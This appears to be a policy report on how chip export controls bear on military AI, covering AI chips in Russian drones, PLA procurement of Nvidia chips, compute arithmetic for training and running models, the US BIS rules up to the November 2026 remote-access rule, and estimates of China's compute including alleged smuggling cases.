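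Less evidence is available for Iran and North Korea. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* (2025) shows a Jetson Orin from a drone downed in June 2025. A Telegram channel with military links judged the drone to be an Iranian original, not a Russian copy. If so, Iran may have fitted the chip, though Russia could have added it after delivery. North Korean state media said in March 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched a test of attack drones equipped with AI, but did not describe the hardware.

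Ukraine also publishes much larger counts of foreign parts, which are easy to misread as counts of AI chips. By early August 2026 its military intelligence agency had identified 5,816 foreign components in 202 Russian weapon systems, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine claims it found over 5,000 foreign-made components* (2026). Prosecutors later put the total since the invasion at more than 16,000, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (2026). Most of the parts these reports name are ordinary electronics. A Geran-4 attack drone shot down in mid-August held nearly 100 non-Russian components, including timing chips, a diode and a microcontroller.

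Such parts show how well export bans work against small, cheap components, though they reveal little about Russian AI. Of the twelve parts in that Geran-4 with readable dates, seven were from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024. Some had gone from a Western company's factory to a Russian drone in about six months, more than four years after the United States and the European Union banned such sales.

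### Open-weight models for targeting and planning

A state can use an open-weight model, one whose parameters are published, such as DeepSeek's, to translate intercepts, summarise reports or draft plans. The number of chips it needs then depends first on memory, because the model's parameters have to fit in the chips' memory.

An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so it needs at least two chips, and four leave comfortable working space. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters and needs about 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte each. That requires 13 chips, or in practice two standard eight-chip servers. A model twice that size would need twice as many servers.

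Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). At only 10% of their rated speed, sixteen H100 chips could process about 11,000 tokens a second with the 70-billion-parameter model, or nearly half a million documents of 2,000 tokens each in a day. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so at 40% of their rated speed the same chips could adapt the model to military material by training it on a billion more tokens in about 18 hours.

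A PLA research laboratory asked for exactly this many H100s in May 2025, according to McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. It wanted them for research on modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek and a 32-billion-parameter one from Alibaba. Together, the models would fill about a sixth of the chips' memory, leaving room to run several copies or retrain them.

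An army that wants such systems at every headquarters needs many more chips. A hundred headquarters with sixteen chips each would need 1,600, and processing live video from many sensors would take more. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) lists combining sensor feeds, running large language models and supporting commanders' decisions among the tasks that require advanced chips, but says that several other applications, particularly in computer vision, do not necessarily require them.

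### What Chinese procurement records show

The PLA advertises many of its purchases openly, partly to attract companies that have not worked with it before. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers found the requests with keyword searches and language models, then read a large subset themselves. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles. Others wanted software to predict the course of international events, or cameras that could track at least 350 vehicles in real time.

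These are requests, and the collection excludes classified ones. Most have small budgets, often with deadlines of three to six months, and none is for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA is trying many things cheaply, but do not claim to know which worked. Many purchases did reach the contract stage. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, also from Georgetown University's CSET, counts 2,857 AI-related contract awards to 1,560 organisations over the same two years.

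DeepSeek's models are the clearest example of open-weight AI in these documents. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents calling for DeepSeek-based tools in six months of 2025, on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. McFaul and Bresnick describe uses including translation, flight-path analysis, control of groups of unmanned vehicles and a cyber training range capable of "intelligent attack". Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which would take human planners 48 hours, but Reuters (2025) could not verify this.

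PLA writers disagree about how useful DeepSeek's models are. The Jamestown Foundation cites experts at an army academy who think R1 is too large for small autonomous platforms and prefer the "more compact" V3. But both models have 671 billion parameters, so neither would fit on a drone. Some of this literature is probably based more on enthusiasm than on engineering analysis.

The evidence on hardware is more disputed. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) draws on more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which over 540 name a particular chip. Nvidia's A100 appears in 177 and the H100 in 58, and both still appear after the United States restricted them. "Acquiring" is too strong a word because the documents show that some suppliers agreed to deliver but do not record final delivery, as The New York Times' *Chinese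 Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) points out. The records also count transactions rather than chips, so one record can cover a single workstation or a large cluster.

The count could also be too low. Chinese universities often hide restricted chips in large orders for many products, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), and military buyers may do the same. Patent filings are somewhat better evidence of use, because applicants describe work they say they have done. Reuters found 35 filings over two years in which researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and seven other defence-linked universities referred to A100s, compared with 15 that cited Huawei's Ascend chips. The universities may have bought the A100s before the ban.

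The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports Nvidia's response that the idea of the PLA relying on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" is silly, because China has more than enough chips of its own for military purposes. Nvidia has an interest in saying this because it wants to sell to China, and units that could easily get equivalent Chinese chips would have little reason to keep asking for restricted ones. But Nvidia is right that the quantities are modest, which indicates what the PLA wants the chips for.

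### Training a frontier model

The number of chips for a training run follows from a simple division:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (operations per second × utilisation × seconds)

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so they achieve only a share of their rated speed. This share is called utilisation. An H100 is rated at about 989 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. At 40% utilisation, it completes about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in a 100-day run (8.64 million seconds). A 2023 US executive order required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Completing a run of that size in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s.

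| Training run (FLOP) | H100s needed for 100 days | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 29 days |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 290 days |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 8 years |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 80 years |

A state that accepts a year-long run needs only 8,000 chips, although the model may be out of date by the time it is finished. The 100-day run takes 39,000 chips at 30% utilisation, or 93,000 if the state uses A100s, which are about a third as fast. The chips also have to exchange results constantly over very fast connections, so a state cannot simply combine servers scattered across a hundred offices.

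The PLA's known purchases are far too small for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. The sixteen H100s that its laboratory requested would take 500 years. The largest contract WireScreen found was for a 474-node cluster at the National University of Defense Technology, worth about $55 million. Even if every node held eight H100s, a generous assumption at $116,000 a node, the run would take about two years. Nvidia's spokesman told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on networks of 100,000 chips or more. That many H100s could complete the run in a month, so 10²⁶ FLOP is probably a modest figure for a frontier model today.

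The small numbers may leave out classified purchases, but McFaul and Bresnick have a simpler explanation. They think that commercial companies, not the Chinese government, train the country's most capable models, which the PLA then adopts. Controls that stopped only military buyers would miss most of the compute behind Chinese military AI.

Training a useful model can also take much less than 10²⁶ FLOP. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with the first export rules. Its technical report gives about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training, equal to about 1,200 chips running for 100 days. That figure leaves out earlier research and failed experiments, so a newcomer would need more.

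Final training is also a shrinking part of developing a model. IFP's *The H20 Problem* argues that running models has become critical to developing better ones. The figures in the table are therefore minimums for a state that wants to stay at the frontier, because it would also need to keep a large stock of chips in use between training runs.

### Do large models or small ones decide wars?

How much compute matters depends on which kind of AI wins wars. Ferguson thinks it will be the kind that needs data centres. He calls it a "dangerous illusion" that drones favour smaller countries, and expects enormous drone forces controlled by large military models to replace today's improvised ones. He argues that no human staff could direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day, and that only AI could react fast enough to an attack by 10,000 drones. If he is right, a state without much compute would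 lose to one that has it, however good its individual drones were.

Ferguson does not estimate how much compute such a force would need, and directing drones may take far less than training a frontier model. His main example, Ukraine, also fits his argument poorly. Ukraine hit nearly 180,000 Russian targets in May 2026, and he gives much of the credit to its start-ups and their direct links with units at the front. AI helps Ukraine find targets, but Ukraine did not have to train a frontier model to hit that many.

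Gupta and Reddie expect the advantage to go to whoever can destroy expensive equipment cheaply. On this view, a small model that makes a cheap drone more likely to hit its target can matter more than a much larger general-purpose model. They propose setting chip limits by testing combinations of data, algorithms and hardware on dangerous tasks, and tightening the limits when a task needs only modest chips. This would be better than guessing, but for drone guidance the tests would probably lead to limits on hardware that hobbyists buy.

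Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, object that policy has focused on whether large models could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, while armies already use AI for surveillance and targeting. They note that Israel's Gospel and Lavender are not foundation models (large general models that others adapt). Limits on training compute would not have restricted either system. The paper instead favours controls on data, particularly keeping personal information out of commercial models, because an army could use it to draw up target lists. That might protect some civilians, but it would not affect a model trained to recognise radars from photographs.

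For general models, the correlation between compute and capability that Hendrycks and colleagues cite is strong, so Khlaaf and colleagues go too far when they say that compute thresholds "falsely correlate" the two. A threshold is still a crude way to use that correlation. Khlaaf and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue that many weapons do not need a general model. Nobody knows whether a force with frontier AI would overwhelm one that had only good small models, because no two such forces have fought.

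### Which programmes chip denial can constrain

Denying a state chips will do very little to keep AI off its drones and missiles. TechRadar reports that Ukrainian intelligence expected Russia to build about 11,000 strike drones in August 2026. Putting a $249 Nvidia Jetson module in each would cost $2.7 million, or just under $14 million if smugglers charged five times the price. Nvidia says it does not sell Jetsons in Russia and cannot track them after sale. Tighter enforcement could interrupt supplies for a while or force engineers to redesign a guidance system, but a coalition that wants fewer of these weapons would probably do better to target the supply of engines or explosives.

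Denying a state chips can limit how widely it uses open-weight models for targeting and planning, but probably can't stop it from having them. Sixteen chips fit in two servers, and a small state could buy them through a single front company. Equipping a whole army takes thousands, and export controls do disrupt purchases on that scale. WireScreen's John Costello told The New York Times that some PLA tenders failed after the controls on China took effect and that the military took about a year to adapt. But a small state might get by on a hundred chips and avoid that disruption.

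Chip denial is most likely to work against frontier training. A few smuggled servers cannot supply a training run that needs 29,000 fast chips in one place, and losing half of those chips would double the length of the run. Larger-scale smuggling and rented computing power can still make denial less effective. In China's case, denial would also have to cover the civilian companies that train the models its army uses. A small state with no AI industry would be easier to keep from training a frontier model, but it has the least reason to try while developers elsewhere publish strong ones. If they stopped publishing, a shortage of chips would hurt it far more.

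## How chip export controls work

The United States has limited China's access to AI chips since October 2022, and its rules are the most developed attempt to deny a state computing power. They apply at several points in the supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the data centres that rent them out. The texts of the rules are good evidence of what Washington forbids, but not of what China fails to obtain. Many analysts also think threats can deter China. Iran, North Korea and Russia face simpler and much stricter controls.

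### Where the supply chain is narrow

Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design most of the AI chips on sale but don't make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them. It is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Foundries print circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside it that supply data fast enough to keep it busy, and three companies make nearly all HBM.

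| Link | Main suppliers | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon and Canon (Japan) for older types | Dutch and Japanese licences; US rules on equipment that depends on American technology |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | US and Japanese licences |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (US) | US checks on whose designs a foundry may make, since January 2025 |
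| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | US rule of December 2024 |
| Finished AI chips | Nvidia and AMD (US) | US performance limits since October 2022 |
| Servers | Dell and Supermicro (US), Foxconn and Quanta (Taiwan) | The same limits, applied to the chips inside |
| Rented computing | Cloud companies and data centres worldwide | US rule of November 2026 |

Blocking chip sales affects a state within months, but the state keeps the chips it has and may learn to make its own. Blocking sales of chipmaking machines makes domestic production slower and more expensive, and the effect can last for years. The machines also need spare parts and skilled engineers, so their suppliers keep some influence after the sale. The October 2022 rule used this influence by forbidding Americans anywhere to support Chinese plants that make certain advanced chips, according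 to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* (2022).

Only the controls on finished chips, servers and rented computing directly affect a small state with no chip industry. It loses nothing when ASML refuses to sell it a lithography machine.

### The legal machinery

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs US chip export controls. A company that wants to send a listed item abroad applies to BIS for a licence, and BIS reviews the application under a policy that depends on the item and the destination. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant shows why it should not. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the licence unless there is a reason to refuse. Under case-by-case review, it starts with neither presumption. In 2023 BIS put AI chips for China under a presumption of denial. Chips for Saudi Arabia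 or Vietnam also needed a licence, but under a presumption of approval unless the buyer belonged to a company from China or another arms-embargoed country (Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists the destinations).

The Entity List restricts exports to named organisations instead of whole countries. Exporters need a licence to send a listed organisation goods that other buyers in the same country can receive without one. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* reports that BIS added 140 organisations in one day in December 2024, mostly Chinese but also some Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean companies. The list's effectiveness depends on the information behind it, and a listed company can set up a new subsidiary faster than officials can identify it.

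Most of the chain lies outside the United States, so the controls rely heavily on the foreign direct product rule. It extends American law to goods made abroad if they are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of a plant whose essential equipment is American. Suppose a company in Shenzhen designs a chip and orders it from a foundry in Taiwan. Even if the chip never enters the United States, the foundry needs a US licence to deliver it if it was made with American etching tools and the buyer falls within one of the rule's categories. Some Entity List entries carry a footnote that triggers this licence requirement. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes how BIS gave two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries such a footnote, after which foundries anywhere needed a licence to supply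 them.

The last part of the system is the end-use check, in which American officials visit to see whether the goods are where the buyer said they would be. They need the host government's consent. In October 2022 BIS announced that it could put a company on the Entity List if the company's government persistently prevented these checks, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022). That gives the company a reason to lobby its government, but without a visit, officials still don't know how the chips are being used.

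### How the rules measure a chip

The rules limit chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The chip runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but its rating is almost the same, because its 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second is multiplied by 8 instead of 16. Multiplying by the bit length therefore stops a manufacturer from changing a chip's rating by quoting its speed on longer or shorter numbers.

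The October 2022 limit was a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's A100, then its main data-centre chip, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, just above the limit. The Jetson Orin NX found in Russian missiles and drones is far below the limit, with a TPP of about 1,260 even at Nvidia's advertised 157 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

Total processing performance (TPP) is a reasonable guide to how useful a chip is for training, which involves a lot of arithmetic. It is a worse guide to how well the chip runs a finished model, because the processor then often waits for data from memory.

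### From the first rule to the H200 licences

The 2022 rule applied only to chips that exceeded the limit on total processing performance (TPP) and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had the same processing speed but slower connections. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to further restrict the technologies China needs to modernise its military. The 2023 revision replaced the connection-speed test with one for performance density, a chip's TPP divided by its area. Without the density test, a buyer could have assembled the same computing power from many smaller chips. The revision also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 destinations and to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

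Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. Its TPP is about 2,370, less than a sixth of an H100's, but it reads its memory faster than an H100, so it runs large models well. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from these sales.

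The H200 is a much larger concession than the H20, with nearly seven times its TPP. It matches the H100's processing speed and has better memory. After the December 2025 decision to allow its sale, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the terms in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The policy moves chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies with a TPP of 20,919, but Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, does not.

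An applicant must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their chips and that the order will not take foundry capacity from them. Total shipments to China of a product such as the H200 may not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test samples in the United States before export. The applicant must also certify that no rule on military use or users prohibits the sale, and that the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Most of these conditions protect American supply, and the two that deal with who uses the chips rely heavily on what the buyer tells the seller.

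The approval figures became public in November 2026. From December 2025 to May 2026 the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 H200s and MI325Xs to Chinese companies, which had asked for 3.4 million, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). At an H100's speed and 40% utilisation, that many chips could complete about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, enough for thirty simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Far fewer chips arrived, and a Commerce official told Congress in July that shipments had begun but were very few (Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026)). Nvidia booked $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October but has since stopped shipping them, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (2026).

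### An embargo and a graded regime

The January 2026 policy offers case-by-case review only for exports to China and Macau. It keeps the presumption of denial for every other country under an American arms embargo, including Iran, North Korea and Russia. The United States also forbids nearly all exports to Iran and North Korea. Since 2022 it has required licences, which it generally refuses, for a long list of ordinary electronics going to Russia.

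The limits on chip exports to China depend on performance, and the Jetson is weak enough to be sold to most Chinese buyers without a licence. The restrictions on Russia depend mainly on the destination, so the same chip cannot legally be sent there. A trader in China can therefore buy a Jetson lawfully and would break the law only by sending it on to Russia.

Washington therefore has few formal restrictions left to add against the states it is least likely to trust. It can close gaps, punish middlemen and put pressure on third countries, but lowering the TPP limit would do little against a country that may not buy any American chips. Tighter limits on China could still help indirectly if they reduced the stock of good chips that Chinese traders could resell.

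### The rule of November 2026

A company that couldn't buy advanced chips could still get their computing power by renting time on chips in another country, having chips diverted through a third country, or ordering its own designs from a foreign foundry (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). Renting appeared to be lawful. The think tank IFP estimates that renting could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, 2026).

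On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule addressing all three routes. Days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting chips. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule aims to stop buyers from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public had commented. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 November as the effective date and 19 January 2027 as the deadline for comments.

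**Rented computing.** A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or any of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to National Law Review, the rule does not cover a Chinese company renting chips in an American data centre, because those chips have not been exported.

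Dividing 12 million by an H100's 15,832 gives 758 chips, or about 750 in round numbers. For Nvidia's faster B200, the same calculation gives 334. With 40% utilisation, 750 H100s running for 100 days would complete

750 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about a fortieth of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the limit keeps a customer of one data centre well short of the frontier. With 750 H100s, the customer could still complete the 2.8 million chip-hours of DeepSeek V3's final training in about five months. The same chips could also run a 70-billion-parameter model at around half a million tokens a second, on the assumptions used earlier for sixteen chips.

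Splitting the work between sites doesn't necessarily avoid the limit. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which pool resources over a network, even if the only link is digital. But a customer that rents 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators apparently stays below the limit at each one. It could not easily train one large model on those chips, but it could run thousands of copies of a trained one.

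The threshold of 750 H100s is high for a small state. It is nearly fifty times what the PLA laboratory requested and almost half of what a hundred headquarters would need. BIS chose a limit that constrains Chinese AI companies, but an Iranian or North Korean front company could do a great deal below it. Wider sanctions may still make the rental illegal.

The rule makes sellers do much of the enforcement. A chip supplier must obtain the data centre's own records of customer checks, including who owns or controls those customers. If the data centre will not or cannot provide these records, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. Data-centre operators also need permission if they start serving Chinese companies above the threshold, even years after buying their chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access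 to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already provided such access have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue.

One broad exemption covers computing used only to run "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. High-bandwidth memory sold separately also falls outside the data-centre control, though other rules restrict it.

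Advanced chips and servers now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will send them on. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports each month what it shipped, how much and to whom. The exemption covers only this part of the rule, so an American company's data centre in Malaysia must still stay within the limit on Chinese customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list, with an exception for preapproved buyers, but the other law firms' summaries name only the other five countries. Chips for the Emirates have needed a licence since 2023, so the disagreement may have little practical effect.

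**Foreign foundries.** Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) and related rules, foundries and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are data-centre chips, which need a licence, unless they can show otherwise. The new rule removes some ways to overturn that presumption when the chip's designer comes from China, another country of concern or one of the five newly listed countries. In those cases, companies can usually overturn it only if BIS has vetted the designer.

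The rule also repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, the January 2025 framework for chips and model weights that the administration had refused to enforce. That framework sorted countries into tiers and let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. This is more than twice the new threshold, though the new threshold is based on access to chips instead of shipments.

Lawyers doubt that BIS has the power to do all of this. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export, because nothing was sent to the user. BIS had also asked Congress for a law on remote access, which has not passed. It now says that since 2023 sellers have needed a licence for chips going to any data centre where a company from a listed country uses more than half the computing power. It invites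 those who sold without one to report themselves. A court might not accept that reading, and until one rules on it, cautious companies will probably refuse more customers than the text requires.

President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said further limits on older Nvidia chips were not yet necessary, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026). Holland & Knight still described the rule as in force on 1 December.

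### Why the rules cannot separate soldiers from civilians

The H200 policy depends on BIS being able to let Chinese companies have chips while keeping those chips from the Chinese military. An H200 performs the same arithmetic for a shopping site as for a targeting system, so officials cannot tell what a chip is for by inspecting it. They have to judge the customer, and many large customers have both civilian and military connections.

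More than 30% of the 879,000 chips approved for export were for four companies now on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged ties to the Chinese military (Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD). Chris McGuire, a former American official, called the figure "astonishing" and questioned whether there had been a serious security review. The timing partly excuses the Commerce Department. Business Today reports that only Tencent was on the list when officials approved the licences, and that the Pentagon added the other three in June. But the companies did not change much between May and June, so such a list is a poor guide to which companies work with an army.

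A small diversion would be hard to notice. Tencent received permission to buy 150,000 chips, and 1% of them, or 1,500, would be almost enough to give a hundred headquarters sixteen each. No public record shows Tencent lending chips to the PLA. If a company did, its total electricity use would barely change, and inspectors who counted the chips would find every one in place.

The army may not need the chips, because it can adopt models that commercial companies train. Holland & Knight notes that the November rule extends beyond the immediate customer to rented computing that a non-Chinese firm uses to train or provide models for a Chinese company. The rule has no comparable way to track a model from a Chinese company to a Chinese military unit. The recommender exemption has a similar weakness, since outsiders would find it hard to tell whether chips used to recommend videos are also used to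 analyse satellite images.

A government that fears military use has to limit the whole country's access to chips or accept that some of the computing power will reach the armed forces. The 2022 and 2023 rules mostly limited the whole country, while the H200 licences leave more risk of military use. Limiting a whole country reduces American companies' sales and burdens many harmless users. These drawbacks may be acceptable for North Korea, but they are large for China. Rules on military users can still make it riskier to supply a weapons laboratory openly.

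### Why allied suppliers matter

When several countries supply the same item, export controls on it are only as strict as those of the most permissive supplier. If the United States stopped selling etching tools and Japan did not, American companies would lose the business and China would still get the tools. EUV lithography is the exception because the Dutch government can block exports on its own. It licensed the export of one EUV machine to a Chinese customer in 2018 but let the licence lapse the following year under American pressure, and ASML never delivered the machine. For older lithography machines and other tools, the United States had to persuade both the Netherlands and Japan, which introduced their own controls in 2023.

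The foreign direct product rule lets the United States restrict foreign-made goods without other governments' consent. But American investigators cannot search a factory in Japan or South Korea, so they need local authorities to help enforce it. Foreign companies can also redesign products to remove American parts, and repeated threats to use the rule give them a reason to. BIS therefore exempted countries with comparable controls, such as Japan and the Netherlands, when it extended the rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024.

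The November rule further strains these relationships. Designers in Israel, a close American partner, cannot qualify for one of the two categories of trusted chip designer, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for those without special approval. Under the rule, import restrictions and Entity List designations could also follow if countries tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). It also reports that Malaysia will require data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use. Pressure can evidently produce cooperation, but a government that checks shipments only because Washington threatens it may not check them thoroughly.

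China's cooperation may matter most for export controls on Iran or North Korea. The United States and its allies can refuse to supply either country, but they can't stop Huawei from selling its own chips there if the Chinese government allows it.

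## How much compute gets through, and how long the delay lasts

Export controls rarely leave a state with no chips. It can still use those it imports lawfully, smuggles, rents abroad or makes at home, and the total determines how much the controls slow its weapons programme. Researchers have measured this total most closely for China, which many analysts think threats can deter. The researchers rely on company accounts, customs data, indictments and press investigations, so their figures for some parts of the total are much more reliable than for others.

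### China's compute in four parts

Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed on 8-bit numbers. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, covers all four sources. The table uses ChinaTalk's figures for all of them except smuggling, where it uses a later and more detailed estimate from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends.

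| Source of compute | H100-equivalents by about the end of 2025 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented capacity abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |

These add up to about 3 million. ChinaTalk used a lower smuggling figure, 452,000, and arrived at 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. In a companion analysis, ChinaTalk worked backwards from the computing that Chinese models need and also reached 2.8 million. The agreement depends on the companion analysis's assumption that about 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. At 10%, the same demand would imply 5.6 million.

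Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to make a cruder comparison between countries. It estimates that about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes.

### Lawful imports

China bought nearly all of its lawful imports while the rules still allowed the sale. It bought A100s before October 2022, then A800s and H800s for a year, and then about 1.5 million H20s. The H20s make up nearly half of the lawful total even though each counts as only 0.15 of an H100. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 at running finished models, so counting in H100s understates the H20s' value to a state that mainly wants to use AI.

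The H200 licences have added little compute so far. Mathur reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that congressional records list large approved orders for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent as "not shipped". If an H200 costs about $30,000, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales in the three months to October comes to about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. Both Washington and Beijing have held up sales. Kumar and Sahu write in *From Chips to LLMs* that Beijing told its agents in January 2026 to block H200 imports, and that the US commerce secretary said in April that Nvidia had sold none because the Chinese government would not let companies buy them.

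Full delivery would have added considerably to China's computing power, though estimates of how much differ. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that 890,000 H200s would raise China's processing power by over 250% relative to its projected 2026 baseline, which implies a baseline of about 350,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Huawei alone to make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, and on that figure the H200s would roughly double the year's supply.

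### Smuggling

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to divert $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to China. They also charged Ruei-Tsang Chang, who worked in the company's Taiwan office, and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. According to *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026), a front company in Southeast Asia allegedly ordered the servers, and a shipping firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. The men allegedly filled a rented warehouse with dummy servers to show auditors, and surveillance cameras recorded people using hair dryers to remove labels and put new serial numbers on the dummies. One auditor was allegedly being entertained at the front company's expense while Sun supplied photographs of the warehouse.

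Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The indictment does not name Super Micro, which says it is cooperating with the investigation. The Wire China calculates in *Inside Job* (2026) that one dollar in every twenty Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025 came from the alleged front company.

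The front company bought the $2.5 billion of servers, but the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of them in China, all in April and May 2025. Prosecutors also say that most of the servers the company ordered went there. Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion into about 141,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete nearly five runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in parallel in 100 days.

The Megaspeed case is less certain because the diversion is still only alleged. Press investigators found that the Singapore company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. If the missing 50,000 all went to China, they would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. However, the chips may be elsewhere, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws, according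 to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

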